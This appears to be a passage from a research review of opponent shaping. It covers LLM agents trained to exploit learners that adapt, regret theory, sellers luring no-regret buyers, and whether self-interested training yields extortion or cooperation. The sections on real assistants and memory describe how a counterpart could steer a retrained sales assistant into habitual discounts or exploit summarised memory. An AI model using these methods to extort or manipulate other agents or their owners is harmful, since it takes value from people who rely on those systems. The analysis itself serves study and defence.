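Segura and colleagues checked whether this extra information alone explained the exploitation. They gave one of two naive learners a running count as well, but cleared it after each game and left its update schedule unchanged. In the prisoner's dilemma both players still ended at 1.00, and in matching pennies both stayed near 0. In chicken, the learner with the count earned 2.60 and its opponent earned 1.38, but this advantage came from the two models' starting tendencies, not from shaping. When the researchers changed the opponent's letters, the learner with the count earned 1.00 and its opponent earned 3.00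 in every run. ShapeLLM earned 2.99 against the opponent with the changed letters.

Papernotes' *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, a third-party summary of the version presented at ICLR 2026, describes a further prisoner's dilemma test in which the shaper had no record of earlier games. Shaping failed there too, so the shaper seems to need both the longer scoring period and a record that covers it to exploit a learner.

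Neither test shows whether a learner would be safer with its own count. The count would be a natural defence to try, because one line in the prompt would reveal a partner that takes without repaying. It might not be enough, since the learner would still have to learn from its training that the line matters.

### How much help the shaper had

Segura and colleagues conclude that agents could be exploited by opponents "with no knowledge or control over them". This is true in that the shaper never saw the learner's weights or changed the learner's settings, but the researchers adjusted the shaper's own settings for each game and each learner. The shaper's learning rate varied by a factor of ten across the exploitation experiments in the main results. With the default settings, results varied widely from run to run. The researchers also trained a new shaper for each learner, so the high scores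 are not evidence that a shaper trained on one learner would work on another.

Results also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt gave the payoffs as a table, the shaper's score in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50 and the learner's rose to 0.53. Segura and colleagues attribute the difference to the shaper's starting tendencies under the new prompt. Exploitation was still severe, but the near-perfect scores in the main experiment came from a favourable setup.

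### What this would mean for a real assistant

An assistant that a company regularly retrains on its conversations resembles the learner in an important respect, because its conversation partners help produce the data that changes it. Segura and colleagues raise this case when discussing language models that keep learning after deployment. But the assistant differs from the learner in at least three ways, which affect the risk differently.

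The first is the amount of practice needed. According to Papernotes, training took 200 to 300 trials, which is 1,000 to 1,500 updates of the learner. If a vendor retrains its assistant once a month, a shaper would need more than 80 years to get that much practice on the real system. An attacker would have to practise on a substitute, such as an open model retrained in a similar way, and hope the strategy carried over.

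The learner in the experiment also had only one partner, whereas an assistant may have thousands. Suppose the learner meets the shaper in a share *s* of its rounds, everyone else always defects, and the learner cannot tell its partners apart. Cooperating loses the learner 1 point each time and gains it at most 3*s* on average, so the shaper can make cooperation worthwhile only if it supplies more than a third of the rounds. A single customer would rarely account for that much of a supplier's data. But if the assistant has the customer's name or order history in its prompt, it can learn to treat that customer differently, and the other customers' data then protects it much less.

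In the laboratory result, the learner trains on its own payoff, but a vendor may use a cruder signal. Suppose a supplier retrains its sales assistant only on conversations that ended in a sale, and one large buyer never orders until it has received two discounts. Every conversation with that buyer in the training data then contains two discounts, so the assistant learns to offer them. It has no examples of what would have happened if it had refused. The buyer's agent only has to hold out for the discounts and doesn't need shaper training. No one appears to have tested this with a real sales assistant, but it requires fewer assumptions than the laboratory result.

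If the steering worked, then unlike Weis and colleagues' adapter, the assistant would keep the habit in later conversations, possibly with other customers, until further training removed it.

### Larger models and free conversation

Segura and colleagues say the main limits of their study are that it used a single small model, one-token moves, and games with two players and two moves. They leave open whether larger models would be better at shaping or harder to shape. According to Papernotes, the conference version adds a second model, Llama 3.2 1B, but it is even smaller. The same method also steered learners into mutual cooperation when the researchers changed the shaper's reward.

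As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the exploitation result with a much larger model or with players that can talk to each other. Conversation could help a shaper, which could make promises or invent reasons for defecting instead of only playing a single letter. It could also help a learner, which could ask why its partner had stopped cooperating.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained models on games such as Avalon, in which players talk publicly and try to work out each other's hidden roles. The trained models became especially good at inferring roles and predicting other players' decisions. In controlled tasks on steering votes and getting teams approved, they also learned to change other players' decisions when the reward explicitly measured that effect. However, the opponents were pretrained models,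 so the study shows influence on choices within a game but doesn't show whether a model can influence what another learns from retraining.

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) has a training objective closer to opponent shaping, because it accounts for a model's influence on its counterpart as well as the model's own interest. Models of several sizes trained this way in two language games became better at strategic reasoning, including in games they had not trained on. But each model trained by playing against itself (self-play), so the gains do not show what such a model would do to a weaker learner retrained on their games.

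## Which adaptive systems can be exploited, and by how much?

The learners in these experiments lost very different amounts. The counterpart that found its best reply to M-FOS kept part of the gains, but Segura and colleagues' Gemma learner ended with less than it would have earned by defecting in every round. Game theorists have studied how much a learning-aware agent, which they call the optimiser, can gain when it knows its counterpart's learning rule and can plan many moves ahead. The optimiser's gain depends largely on its counterpart's regret.

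### Regret

Regret is how much more a player would have earned by sticking to the single best choice in every round, with the other side's behaviour held fixed. For example, the supplier's pricing bot earned $9 in thirty days because the manufacturer's agent refused to buy for four days and then bought only at a margin of $1. Against that buying rule, a constant margin of $1 would have sold on the other 26 days and earned $26, so the bot's regret is $17, or about 57 cents a day.

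The bot also earned $81 less than its frozen copy would have. Regret is calculated with the buyer's rule held fixed, so it does not include this larger loss.

For *n* rounds, let u(a, i) be the payoff that move *a* would have earned in round *i*, and let aᵢ be the move the learner made. Then

regret per round = (1/n) × [maxₐ Σᵢ u(a, i) − Σᵢ u(aᵢ, i)].

A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the other side does. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the standard ways to build one. One method, exponential weights, makes a move more likely the more it would have earned so far. With *k* possible moves and payoffs that span a range *h*, its regret per round over *n* rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n). A deterministic learner has no such guarantee, because an opponent that predicts each move can always make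 it the wrong one. The supplier's bot follows a fixed formula, so it is not a no-regret learner.

### What an optimiser can always secure

The Stackelberg value is the most a player can get by committing first to a strategy that the other player then answers optimally. Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan proved in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners* (2019) that, under mild assumptions, an optimiser can always get about this much against a no-regret learner by playing the same strategy in every round. Because that strategy never changes, the learner settles on its best response to it.

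Even this guaranteed amount can be very bad for the learner. Amin and colleagues' buyer, which accepts only tiny prices, has a Stackelberg value of nearly the item's full worth, so it can take almost all the gains without clever timing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to any single-round commitment, so with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the Stackelberg value is 1, and a no-regret learner ends up defecting in nearly every round. Extortion gains nothing against such a learner, but a fair partner can't get it to cooperate either. Weis and colleagues' adapter could be extorted because it responded to how the other side's later moves depended on its own. Over a whole game, cooperating can be the best response to an extorting agent even though it produces regret in every round.

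The Gemma learner, by contrast, gave up 1 point in nearly every round by cooperating, so its regret was about 1 per round.

### A game in which the optimiser gets more

Many standard no-regret algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they almost never choose a move whose average past payoff is clearly worse than the best move's. Examples are exponential weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to each move's total past payoff and picks the highest. Deng and colleagues showed that an optimiser can get strictly more than its Stackelberg value against such learners in some games where the learner has more than two moves.

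Hartline presents one of these games. With one small payoff set to 0.1, it looks like this, with the optimiser's payoff listed first:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimiser plays Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Optimiser plays Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser earns the most when it plays Down and the learner plays Right, but the learner's best response to Down is Mid. If the optimiser commits to playing Up with probability *p* above 0.91, the learner responds with Left and the optimiser earns 0. If *p* is between 0.5 and 0.91, the learner responds with Right and the optimiser earns 2 − 4*p*, which is at most 0. If *p* is below 0.5, the learner responds with Mid and the optimiser loses 2. The most the optimiser can earn by committing to a strategy, its Stackelberg value, is therefore 0.

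An optimiser that changes its play partway through does much better. Suppose the game lasts 200 rounds. As a simplification, suppose also that the learner always plays the move that would have earned the most so far if the learner had played it in every round.

| Rounds | Optimiser plays | Learner plays | Running totals at the end (Left, Mid, Right) | Optimiser earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Up | Left | 10, −100, 0 | 0 |
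| 101–110 | Down | Left | 0, −90, 0 | 0 |
| 111–200 | Down | Right | −90, 0, 0 | 180 |

After 100 rounds of Up, Mid's record is so bad that the learner avoids it for the rest of the game, although Mid is its best move from round 101 onwards. The optimiser earns 180, or 0.9 per round. Against a frozen copy of the learner that kept playing Left, the optimiser would have earned 0 whatever it did.

The learner also ends with a total of 0. No single move played throughout would have given it more, so it has no regret by the usual measure. A real mean-based learner would shift gradually from Left to Right, so the optimiser would earn somewhat less than 180.

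### Why a learner with no swap regret caps the gain

Swap regret is a stricter measure than ordinary regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) defines it by comparing what the learner did with every fixed rule for replacing its moves, such as "whenever I played Right, play Mid instead". In the game above, that rule would have earned the learner 1 more in each of the last 90 rounds. The learner's swap regret is therefore 90/200 = 0.45 per round, even though its ordinary regret is zero.

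Deng and colleagues proved that if a learner's swap regret shrinks to zero, the optimiser cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. In the rounds where the learner made a given move, that move must be close to a best response to the optimiser's average play over those rounds, because otherwise the learner would have gained by switching to another move. The optimiser therefore earns about what it would have earned in those rounds by committing to its average play, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. This holds for each of the learner's moves, so it holds for the whole game.

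In practice, a no-swap-regret learner keeps a separate record for each of its moves. When it switches to Right in round 111, it starts a fresh record in which Mid immediately does better than Right by 1 per round. It soon switches to Mid, and the optimiser then loses 2 per round.

If there are only two moves, a learner with no ordinary regret also has no swap regret, because "always play B" changes only the rounds in which the learner played A. The example therefore needs a third move.

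The cap tightens only as fast as the learner's swap regret falls, which can be slow. In the game above, the optimiser's average gain can be up to twice the learner's swap regret, and it earned exactly twice the regret when the regret was 0.45. The best bound Hartline gives for the standard construction is 2h√(k ln k / n). With three moves and payoffs from −1 to 1, the bound after 200 rounds is 0.51, which is too high to rule out the exploitation in the table. The bound guarantees a swap regret of 0.05 only after about 21,000 rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and a learner may do better.

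In other games, the optimiser can gain a lot even when the learner has very little regret. Hartline describes a game in which the optimiser earns 1 if it plays Up while the learner plays Left, and the learner would have earned a small amount ε by playing Right instead. All other payoffs are zero. If ε is 0.01, the optimiser can collect 0.5 per round against a learner whose swap regret is only 0.005 per round, although the Stackelberg value is 0. The learner loses very little, so the optimiser's gain alone is a poor measure of the harm.

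### A seller that starts by giving its product away

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, found the same weakness in a market. A seller offers one item per round to a single buyer. The item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. The buyer knows the value before each round and keeps separate running totals for each value.

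A fixed price earns the seller at most 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and then charges 1.

- In rounds when the item is worth 1, the buyer always takes it, because the price is never above its value.
- When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 each time in the first half and loses 1/2 each time in the second. Its total for taking the item doesn't reach zero until the last round, so it keeps buying.
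- When the item is worth 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 each time and then loses 3/4 each time. Its total reaches zero around round 800, and it stops.

The seller sells in every round from 601 to 800 and in half of the last 400, earning 400 in total. Braverman and colleagues show that with more bidding options and careful timing, the seller can collect nearly everything the item is worth to the buyer, here almost 600. The seller can fix the whole schedule in advance, without knowing how often the buyer has each value.

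How much this hurts the buyer depends on what you compare it with. In the simple version, the buyer ends 150 ahead. A fixed price of 1/4 would have left it 300 ahead, but a fixed price of 1/2 would have earned the seller as much as 1/4 and left the buyer with the same 150. When the seller takes the full value, the buyer keeps nothing. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether an exploitable buyer could sometimes end up better off than one that the seller cannot exploit.

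They also designed a learner that limits the seller to about the fixed-price revenue. It compares its results with those it would have gotten by playing as if the item were worth less. In the example, a buyer with value 1/2 would have been 50 better off playing as it did when its value was 1/4, because it would have stopped at round 800.

A buyer that never bids more than the item is worth is only partly protected, because the seller can still set high prices and lower them over time. If a bid of 1/2 always wins but a bid of 1/4 wins only after the first 400 rounds, the seller earns 350. When the item is worth 1, the buyer pays 1/2 throughout, because a bid of 1/4 earns nothing in the first 400 rounds and its total payoff never catches up with that of a bid of 1/2.

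*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the full-value result to several mean-based buyers at once. The seller only has to know that the buyers are mean-based, not their exact algorithms. According to the paper, the auction's main practical weakness is that it relies on luring buyers into bidding far above what the item is worth to them.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

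The examples above are simple enough to plan by hand, but the optimiser's planning problem is difficult in general. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) explains that each of the optimiser's moves changes the learner's accumulated experience, so a profitable plan may pass through situations that a constant strategy would never reach. Intractability results, such as the one in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025), concern the best possible plan in the hardest games, so they don't protect a buyer from a seller whose simple plan is good but not optimal.

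The problem is much easier against a no-swap-regret learner. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) shows that the optimiser's best long-run response is to play its Stackelberg strategy in every round, which it can compute efficiently if it knows both players' payoffs. Two other papers consider optimisers that lack some of this information. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies an optimiser that receives advice about the learner's algorithm. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) measures how far an optimiser falls short of the Stackelberg value while it tries to steer the learner there.

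In some games, an optimiser can gain little by exploiting an adaptive opponent. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) includes a matching-pennies example in which one measure of the optimiser's extra gain cannot grow faster than the square root of the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, that limits the gain to at most the order of 100, or 0.01 per round. ShapeLLM's 0.99 per round at matching pennies depended on an unusually predictable opponent.

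### Advertising bidders and pricing algorithms

Of the systems in use today, automated bidders for online advertising fit the theory best. They bid in very many similar auctions, choose from a list of numerical bids and learn the result each time. Braverman and colleagues cite a study by Denis Nekipelov and colleagues, which found that the behaviour of most bidders on Microsoft's search engine Bing is consistent with no-regret learning.

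That finding is weaker than it sounds. Nobody outside the company knows what a click is worth to a bidder, so the test only checks whether some value would make the bids look like low-regret play. The test also measures ordinary regret, so it cannot distinguish a mean-based bidder, which a seller can exploit, from a no-swap-regret bidder, which a seller cannot exploit beyond the cap. Search engines generally keep their formulas for minimum prices secret, and Braverman and colleagues mention only anecdotal evidence that these prices change over time for a sole bidder. Such changes could reflect a falling-price scheme or ordinary price adjustments.

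Common ad auctions never reward a bid above the bidder's value, so a sensible bidder faces the milder scheme, which earned 350 in the example. Bidders may also have a budget and a minimum return on spending, which the basic theory leaves out. *Learning to Price against a Budget and ROI Constrained Buyer* (2021) includes these limits but studies how quickly a seller can learn to price against such buyers.

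Sellers' pricing algorithms are more varied. The most studied kind is Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each price from experience. Hartline points out that its guarantees assume an environment that responds to its prices in a fixed way, whereas a rival that is also learning changes its responses. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which try the price that could plausibly turn out best, are likewise reliable only when demand follows the same probabilities in every round. Both kinds therefore lack the property that would cap an optimiser's gain.

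This does not mean that an optimiser could easily exploit these pricing algorithms. Most experiments with them have measured whether they push prices above the competitive level when they play each other. In some studies they learned to punish price cuts, much as tit-for-tat does, and in others prices stayed high because the algorithms made statistical mistakes. An algorithm that punishes price cuts might even be harder to exploit than one that simply adapts, as the supplier's bot does.

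### Agents that choose tools by past performance

An AI agent may choose among search services or data providers based on how well each has worked before. This is a bandit problem, in which the learner sees only the result of the option it picked. According to *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), classical bandit algorithms typically assume that each option's payoffs follow a fixed distribution. A provider can break that assumption by changing its price or quality.

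Suppose an agent's usual tool is worth 50 cents per call after costs. A new vendor's tool is worth 90 cents per call for the first 100 calls. Then the vendor raises the price by 60 cents, so the tool is worth only 30. An agent that compares the tools' average value per call stays for another 200 calls, until the new tool's average has fallen to 50 cents.

With only these two tools, the vendor gains nothing from the trick. A constant price 40 cents above the introductory one would have just matched the old tool and earned the vendor the same amount over the 300 calls. The theory predicts this, because an agent with two options that has no regret also has no swap regret. The trick becomes profitable when the agent has a third option to misjudge, or when some calls are worth more to the agent than others, as with Braverman and colleagues' buyer. Real tool use usually has both features.

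Language models can learn to make such choices. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models with 7 billion parameters on bandit tasks, and their regret became comparable to that of classical algorithms. The models trained on sequences of 50 choices and still performed well on sequences of 300. But each option's odds stayed fixed in these tasks, so the results don't show how the models would cope with a vendor that lowers quality on purpose. The trained models also tended to favour whichever option had looked best so far, which a vendor could exploit with an introductory offer.

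### Language models that adapt in context

Researchers can directly measure whether a language model has low regret. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and some weaker models on repeated choices between two options. After each round, the prompt listed the losses from both options in every round so far, and the model gave its probability of picking each option next. The prompt did not mention regret or tell the model how to use the history.

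In most tests, regret per round fell over time, and GPT-4 sometimes had less regret than standard algorithms. The models also played repeated games against each other, with similar results. But the decline could be slow. In a 500-round test with random costs, GPT-4o's total regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.85, compared with 0.60 and 0.52 for two standard algorithms. At those rates, playing ten times as many rounds would cut regret per round by about 29% for GPT-4o, and by 60% and 67% for the algorithms.

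The models no longer had low regret when the costs depended on their own choices. In one test, whichever option the model was more likely to choose next cost 10, and the other cost nothing. A model that gives one option a probability of 60% loses an average of 6 per round, whereas the better of the two fixed choices costs at most 5 per round on average. Only a player that stays close to 50–50 avoids steady regret. Over 20 runs, Park and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Of the tests, this one is the most similar to play against an optimiser, which also chooses its moves according to what the learner is about to do.

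There is also a reason to expect language models to be mean-based. The models' explanations of their choices tended to refer to sums or averages of past results, and the models tended to add some randomness. Park and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the training data, a model trained to predict human decisions would behave like follow-the-perturbed-leader. If real models behave this way, the lure that works on Braverman and colleagues' buyer should work on them too.

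However, GPT-4 also predicted the next cost when costs alternated in a regular pattern, which a purely mean-based learner would not do. A model that detects patterns might stop buying soon after a free item starts to cost 1. Nobody appears to have tried this lure on a language model, and the models in these tests are old.

Later work also suggests that language models do not automatically achieve low regret. Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, write that these models can struggle even with basic repeated decisions, and they fine-tune models on the models' own low-regret decisions. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) trains a model directly to reduce swap regret, but the network is much simpler than a deployed assistant. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examines the internal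 workings of three open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters and traces their difficulties to weak links between what a model observes, what it believes about its opponent and what it does.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that reasoning models will eventually reach equilibrium play without special training if they infer an opponent's strategy from the history and respond to it. The argument applies to games that never end, and in the experiments copies of one 27-billion-parameter model played each other. Neither the argument nor the experiments show what happens when an opponent tries to exploit the model before play reaches equilibrium.

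### Assistants with memory

An assistant that keeps notes on past conversations can carry its adaptation into later ones without any change to its weights, which gives an optimiser many more rounds of interaction. No one appears to have measured such an assistant's regret against a strategic user, so it isn't clear which assumption it satisfies. The closest theoretical work is *Where Should Learning Live?* (2026), which analyses regret for systems that adapt through stored text, their parameters, or both.

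In one test by Park and colleagues, the costs alternated for a while, and then one option cost 10 in every round. GPT-4 did better than the standard algorithms when its prompt contained the full history, but much worse when the prompt gave only totals. Memory systems often store summaries to save space, and a summary such as "this customer usually accepts the first offer" doesn't show when the behaviour changed. The optimiser in the three-move game relies on the same weakness.

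How a prompt presents the history probably matters in other ways too. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) compared agents that saw their past payoffs with agents that saw their regrets. The agents that saw regrets didn't have to work out what they should have done.

### What the theorems leave out

The guarantees are about long games, but the supplier's bot changed its price for thirty days, and a negotiation may last only ten messages. Over so few rounds, a no-swap-regret algorithm's guarantee rules out little exploitation. The optimiser also has less time to set up the exploitation, though, and in the three-move game it earned nothing in the first 110 rounds. In short interactions, a counterpart's starting tendencies are likely to matter more than its learning rule.

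The theory also assumes a fixed list of moves with a known payoff for each. Two agents that bargain in free text have no such list, and nobody can say what every possible message would have earned. Even with a fixed list, the guarantees can take many rounds to reach if the list is long. With 1,000 possible messages, Hartline's bound guarantees an ordinary regret of at most 10% of the payoff range after about 2,800 rounds, but the same guarantee for swap regret takes about 2.8 million.

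Negotiators also have private information and take turns. Hartline notes that low swap regret is not enough to prevent manipulation in games with either feature. Yishay Mansour and colleagues (2022) proposed a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, for games with private information. There seems to be no evidence on whether any language model has low polytope swap regret.

Finally, the learner in these models plays until the end. Braverman and colleagues' buyer may decline the item in any round, but it never leaves for another seller. If it left for good after the 600 free rounds, the seller would have earned nothing. A counterpart that can leave therefore makes long lures risky, and the optimiser has to offer at least as much as the alternative. The option to leave helps the counterpart only if it leaves in time. A mean-based learner that treats leaving as one more option will leave too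 late, because it compares running totals and will stay until its losses have used up its early gains.

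## Would self-interested training produce exploitation or cooperation?

The optimisers in these theorems are designed to exploit their counterparts, but a company that trains a purchasing agent usually doesn't intend it to exploit anyone. The company rewards the agent for saving money and keeps whatever behaviour results. In experiments, this kind of training has led to extortion, stable cooperation and mutual defection, depending mostly on which partners the agent trained with.

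### Training against naive learners

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained learning-aware agents against naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1, −1, 2 and 0. They scored each learning-aware agent on its total payoff over its partner's whole learning period. The agents learned to extort their partners, even when they started out always defecting. Their strategies came close to those Press and Dyson had derived algebraically.

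The agent's objective does not include the other side's share, so the agent has no reason to leave a naive learner more than is needed to keep that learner cooperating.

These runs used exact expected payoffs. When the agents had to learn from games they played, the result depended on how the training method assigned credit. The naive learner updated its weights after each 10-round game, using 16 copies of the game played in parallel. One cooperative move by the agent therefore had only a small influence on the update, but the update changed the learner's play in all 16 of the next games. COALA-PG, the method Meulemans and colleagues designed, accounts for both effects. The M-FOS rule gives the current game's payoff 16 times too much weight relative to later games, so the agent learns mostly from the payoff it loses by cooperating now and very little from the payoff it gains later.

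Agents trained with COALA-PG got naive learners to cooperate, then exploited them towards the end of a series of 20 games. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start. Lu and colleagues obtained strong M-FOS results in the prisoner's dilemma, but they used exact payoffs, so their results don't contradict this. Weak partners are therefore not enough to produce extortion. If the training method estimates the delayed effects of an agent's actions incorrectly, the agent simply learns to defect, which earns less than extortion.

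Meulemans and colleagues also tried a small grid world with an orchard and a river. Picking an apple earns a point, but apples grow more slowly as dirt fills the river, so someone has to clean it. A player can also "zap" the other, which freezes it for five steps. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and less of the zapping. Because more apples grew, the naive learners still earned more than they did with partners trained by other methods, so an owner who chose partners by their own agent's earnings would have picked the exploiter.

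### Selection by the market

Extortion could also spread without any training that rewards it directly. Suppose the manufacturer from the pricing example tries both versions of its purchasing agent against the supplier's bot, each for a month. The version that refuses to buy for the first four days gains $81, and the other gains $28. The manufacturer keeps the first version and doesn't need to know why it did better.

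*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses this kind of process as a selection pressure that could favour undesirable dispositions and capabilities in AI agents. It distinguishes selection pressures from competitive pressures, which can exist where nothing adapts. Sellers with fixed price lists may compete fiercely, but this makes them more exploitative only if someone retrains them or replaces the ones that lose.

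This could happen, but the strength of the pressure would depend on what the owners on both sides measure. If a supplier compared its bot's $9 with the $90 a frozen copy would have earned, it would withdraw the bot, and the refusing agent would lose its advantage. If the supplier only checked whether the bot made a profit, it would keep the bot.

### Why two extorting agents become fairer

Extortion does badly when it meets itself, as Sigmund and Nowak pointed out. What happens next depends on whether the agents can still learn.

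The repaying agent from the small prisoner's dilemma makes the reason easy to calculate. Suppose two such agents both cooperate in the first round. After that, agent A repays each cooperative move with probability *r* and agent B with probability *s*. Over a long game, A's total payoff is

(1 + 2s − r) / (1 − rs).

With r = s = 5/7, each agent repays too rarely to sustain cooperation. Mutual defection soon sets in, and each agent's total is only 3.5 points. If A starts to repay every time, A's total rises to 5 and B's to 8, so A benefits even though B gains more. If B then also repays every time, cooperation never stops, and each earns 100 points in a 100-round game.

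Raising *r* increases A's total whenever *s* is above 1/2. An extorting agent has to stay above that same level for its partner to gain by cooperating. So the offer that makes extortion work on a naive learner also gives another extorting agent a reason to become fairer.

Weis and colleagues paired agents that had learned to extort an adaptive opponent. Within a game, each agent's attempt at extortion pushed the other to cooperate more, since both could adapt in context. Over many games, weight updates reinforced this change. Meulemans and colleagues found the same shift towards cooperation when they let agents that had practised on naive learners play each other.

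A group made up only of learning-aware agents did not learn to cooperate. Each agent updated its weights only after a series of games, so no agent could see another learn during the series. The training signal therefore contained no information about how defecting today changes what a partner does later, and the agents stayed in mutual defection. They learned to cooperate when the group also included naive learners. Playing against naive learners moved the agents from defection towards extortion, and playing against each other moved them from extortion towards cooperation.

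The effect was strong enough that mutual defection was no longer stable. Agents that began with about a 1% chance of cooperating in any situation learned to cooperate with each other. Tit-for-tat was not stable either. Agents that started with it moved to strategies that changed naive learners' behaviour faster, although they still cooperated fully with each other.

The same two forces explain a result for LOLA, the method that looks ahead to the other agent's next learning steps. LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but as the number of steps grew to 20, they did worse against each other because each was trying to extort the other. When Meulemans and colleagues fixed the weights of one of these far-sighted agents and trained a new naive learner against it, the agent extorted the learner.

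Their explanation is that LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts with the other agent's current strategy. After a few simulated steps, that learner still resembles the other LOLA agent, so the agent trains against an equal as well as a learner. After 20 steps, the resemblance is gone and only the incentive to extort remains. Adding a term for payoffs against the other agent's actual strategy improved the result. Looking further ahead therefore didn't make these agents more cooperative.

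### A mixed pool without naive learners

Weis and colleagues tested whether cooperation could emerge without separate naive learners. Their agents played half of their games against other learning agents and half against random fixed strategies like those used to train the adapter, without being told which kind of partner they faced. Both the PPI and the A2C agents ended up cooperating with each other across 10 seeds.

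In this pool, the learning agents take the place of the naive learners. The random strategies lead them to adapt during the game, which makes them vulnerable to extortion by each other. Before training had settled, both kinds of agent tried to extort their partners in the opening rounds, and their partners then cooperated more. When the partner turned out to be a fixed strategy that didn't reciprocate, the agents mostly defected.

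To find out which parts of this setup mattered, Weis and colleagues removed them one at a time. Both changes ended in mutual defection.

The first test removed the random strategies, so the agents played only against other learning agents. For PPI, it also pretrained the network on random moves instead of games between random strategies, because those games would have taught the network to adapt to its opponent within a game. The agents then had no reason to learn that skill. Without a partner that reacts during the game, training leads agents to stop cooperating, as it does with two naive learners.

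The other test kept the random, fixed strategies, but each agent was told at the start whom it was facing. It received the probabilities of a fixed strategy, or a row of zeros if its opponent was another learning agent. Half of the games were still against random strategies, but the agents no longer needed to infer the probabilities from the moves.

Weis and colleagues conclude that the need to infer the partner's strategy is critical for cooperation. The labels probably also let the agent learn one way of playing against random strategies and another against learning agents. What it learned from random strategies would then not have affected its behaviour towards learning agents, which would have developed as if the pool contained only them.

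### When does extortion pay?

The share of naive learners matters because extortion works against a learner but fails against a partner that insists on equal terms. The following calculation illustrates this using the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the extorting agent with factor 3. It is not a result from any of these papers.

Suppose a share *n* of an agent's partners are naive learners that have learned to cooperate fully, and the rest play tit-for-tat. The extorting agent averages 3.73 against a naive learner and 1 against tit-for-tat, where play ends in mutual defection. Its average over all partners is

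3.73n + 1 × (1 − n).

An agent that plays tit-for-tat averages 3 against both kinds. Always extorting is therefore better only if *n* is above 11/15, or about 73%. Harsher extortion lowers the threshold, but never below 60%.

An agent that recognises its partners can extort the naive learners and cooperate with everyone else. It averages

3.73n + 3 × (1 − n),

which is above 3 for any *n* above zero.

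| Share of naive learners | Always extorts | Always plays tit-for-tat | Extorts only naive learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.68 | 3.00 | 3.18 |
| 50% | 2.36 | 3.00 | 3.36 |
| 75% | 3.05 | 3.00 | 3.55 |
| 90% | 3.45 | 3.00 | 3.65 |

An agent can also recognise a tit-for-tat player while losing few points. Defecting once as a test earns 5 points and then 0, compared with 3 and 3 for continued cooperation, so each test loses 1 point. Three tests in a 100-round game lose an average of 0.03 points per round. If three tests are enough to tell the partners apart, testing is worthwhile once about 4% of partners are naive learners.

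The calculation leaves out the time a naive learner takes to reach full cooperation, during which the extorting agent earns less than 3.73. With short games or slow learners, the advantage could disappear. The calculation also assumes a fixed mix of partners, but in a real market the share of naive learners would fall if their owners noticed the losses.

### Does cooperation among equals protect the weak?

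Strong agents that learn to cooperate with each other may still exploit weaker ones. The agent in the last column of the table, for example, is fair to its equals but extorts all other agents.

Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents that cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners. In the training pool, 75% of the partners were naive learners and the rest were other learning-aware agents. Each agent had a recurrent network that kept a record of all the games in a series. The agents weren't told who their partners were, so they must have inferred the difference from play. The pattern was similar in the orchard game, where the learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly among themselves but left more of it to naive partners.

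An agent's place in this order depends on more than its sophistication. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a COALA-PG agent alongside an M-FOS agent, with naive learners in the pool, the two agents cooperated and earned about 0.85 each, even though M-FOS agents on their own had fallen into mutual defection. They did not test COALA-PG against LOLA, but they expect it would extort LOLA as it would a naive learner. A LOLA agent anticipates its partner's learning but updates its weights as quickly as a naive learner. An agent that updates more slowly can observe LOLA's learning from start to finish over many practice runs. So a learning-aware agent can be the weaker one if its partner learns on a longer timescale.

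In the illustration, recognising a partner always benefits the agent. This looks inconsistent with the labelled pool of Weis and colleagues, where agents knew their partners from the start and ended in mutual defection.

The tit-for-tat players in the illustration already cooperate, so knowing who they are can only help. In the labelled pool, the agents have not yet learned to cooperate. They learn to cooperate by adapting to each other, and the labels removed their reason to learn how to adapt. The weak partners were also fixed strategies that couldn't learn, so an agent could not have learned from the labels how to extort a learner.

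Meulemans and colleagues trained their agents in a pool that included real learners to practise on. The agents had to recognise their partners from the moves, so they kept the ability to adapt. If the partners had been labelled, the agents would probably have extorted those labelled as naive and defected against each other, since training among labelled equals is much like training in a group without naive learners. Nobody appears to have tested this.

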